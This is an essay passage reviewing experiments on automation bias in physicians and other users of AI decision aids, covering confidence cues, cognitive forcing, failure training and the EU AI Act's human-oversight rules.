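A general warning doesn't help users decide which outputs to check. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), Qazi and colleagues tested a more specific measure as a follow-up to their earlier trial on flawed diagnostic advice. Seventy-two physicians with training in AI evaluated six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had put serious errors into three of the recommendations.

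Half of the physicians in the trial were a control group and saw only the recommendations. The other half also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating and a coloured traffic light. The ratings were averages from three other language models. Physicians who saw these cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher for diagnostic reasoning (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

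The published summary gives only the overall difference, so it does not show whether physicians caught more errors, made better use of the correct recommendations, or both. If all the improvement came from the three flawed cases, scores on those cases rose by about 15 points. The summary also doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the traffic light and how much from the benchmark figure.

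Physicians could also over-rely on the traffic light, since it is itself an automated aid. If it is green for a wrong recommendation, they may be less likely to check than if there were no light. The three models could probably recognise many of the errors the researchers inserted, but they might do worse on ChatGPT's own errors, because language models can share gaps in knowledge. A better test would use ChatGPT's own errors and report how well physicians did when the light was wrong.

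### Making people think first

Cognitive forcing means designing an aid so that users have to think before they can accept its output. Much of the research on cognitive forcing with AI started with a 2021 experiment by Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos, in which 199 people made decisions about the nutrients in meals, some of them with a simulated AI. In one of the three forcing designs, people recorded their own answer before they saw the AI's. In another, they had to wait for the AI's answer, and in the third, they saw it only if they asked.

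People followed fewer wrong recommendations with these designs than with ordinary explanations. However, Vasconcelos and colleagues point out that people also followed fewer correct ones, so their overall accuracy did not improve significantly. They performed best with the designs they liked and trusted least. The benefit was larger for people who enjoy demanding thinking, which suggests that these designs may help least those most inclined to skip checks.

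Later experiments have often found no benefit. In the heart-sounds study, participants who answered first did no better than the others on the recordings where the program was always wrong. In the dermatology experiments, Xu and colleagues randomly varied whether people saw the AI's answer before or after giving their own. Final accuracy was practically the same either way for both lay people and physicians.

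Xu and colleagues still recommend that clinicians answer first, because more people deferred completely when they saw the AI's answer first. They counted people as deferring completely if they were right only on images where the AI was also right. Among lay people, the share who did so was 8.4 percentage points higher with the AI's answer first, but the increase was not significant. Among physicians, the largest increase was 19 points, with the language model's explanations, but this is only three or four people, because the 153 physicians were spread over eight conditions, with about 19 in each.

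Chen, Luo and Sra (2025), in *Engaging with AI*, tested other ways of making people think. Their 108 participants used an AI system to help plan meals for people with diabetes. They first saw the system's advice without further support and followed it rather indiscriminately, giving up 94 of 203 correct answers when the system was wrong and correcting 200 of 481 wrong answers when it was right.

Chen and colleagues then gave each group of 18 people a different form of support. Accuracy improved significantly for people who saw the system's confidence alongside their own, but not for those who had to answer the system's questions about its advice or those who entered their own assessment. With such small groups, the experiment may have missed benefits of those two designs. But they also took more effort, which the researchers suspect may have made performance worse.

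The forcing designs place different demands on users. Someone who has to answer before seeing the aid's answer does the whole task unaided and then compares the two, so the aid can't save her any work. If the radiologist has to write her own report before she opens the program's draft, she will spend longer on each scan than she did without the program. That may be worthwhile if the program catches cancers she misses, but not if its purpose is to save time. A compulsory wait also takes time, but it doesn't require her to think about the scan.

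Answering first can also lead people to defend their initial answer. Clinicians in the studies that Campagner and colleagues analysed often kept wrong first answers when the AI was right. A hospital that introduces this rule should therefore use the recorded first answers to count both the good corrections its doctors reject and the errors they catch.

### Practice with failures

People may take an aid's errors more seriously after experiencing some. In 2008, Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Dietrich Manzey tested this with 24 people who learned to supervise a simulated process-control system. An aid diagnosed faults, and participants could check its diagnoses by opening the relevant readings. During training, some participants saw a few wrong diagnoses, while the others only heard that the aid could fail.

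Participants who had experienced failures later checked the aid's diagnoses more thoroughly, though participants in general still checked less than they should have. Those who followed a wrong diagnosis tended to have checked least. With only 24 participants, the experiment was too small to establish how far the training would reduce commission errors. The life-support experiment showed that more checking does not guarantee fewer errors.

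After failure training, people work harder because they check more. They could also start rejecting good advice. Vicente and Matute cite studies in which people who saw an AI fail early followed its advice less, and note that a bad first impression can make people too reluctant to use it. Trainers could reduce this risk by showing the kinds of cases the aid handles well as well as the kinds it gets wrong. The radiologist would learn more from ten missed nodules near the heart than from ten random errors, because she would know where to look more carefully.

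Such training needs updating when the aid changes. If a new version of the program does well near the heart but badly at the edges of the lung, a user trained on the old version will focus on the wrong area.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act is unusual among laws in naming automation bias. Article 14 covers human oversight of high-risk AI systems, which include many of those used in hiring, credit scoring and law enforcement. It requires providers to design these systems so that the people who oversee them can stay aware of a possible tendency to rely on the output automatically or too much. The design must also let them understand the system's limitations, interpret its output correctly, override that output, and stop the system.

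These rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed in 2026 to postpone them. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in listed areas such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law covers.

Awareness alone is a modest goal, since most participants in Vicente and Matute's third experiment knew that the AI made errors and still followed many of them. A provider might try to meet the requirement with an on-screen warning, which may not help people catch more errors. Explaining each output could make overseers more likely to accept it when it is wrong, even if the explanation seems to help them interpret it correctly.

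Vicente and Matute also object that current legislation does not define adequate supervision or specify how to ensure that people can intervene meaningfully. The Act requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, but it does not specify how much time those people should have for each decision. Someone who has to approve a case every ten seconds can hardly examine the raw data.

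A regulator could instead ask providers for evidence that their safeguards work. A provider might have typical users work through realistic cases, some with planted errors, at their normal pace, with and without each safeguard. It would then report the share of errors they caught, the share of correct outputs they rejected, and the time they took. The planted errors would have to be about as rare as errors in normal use.
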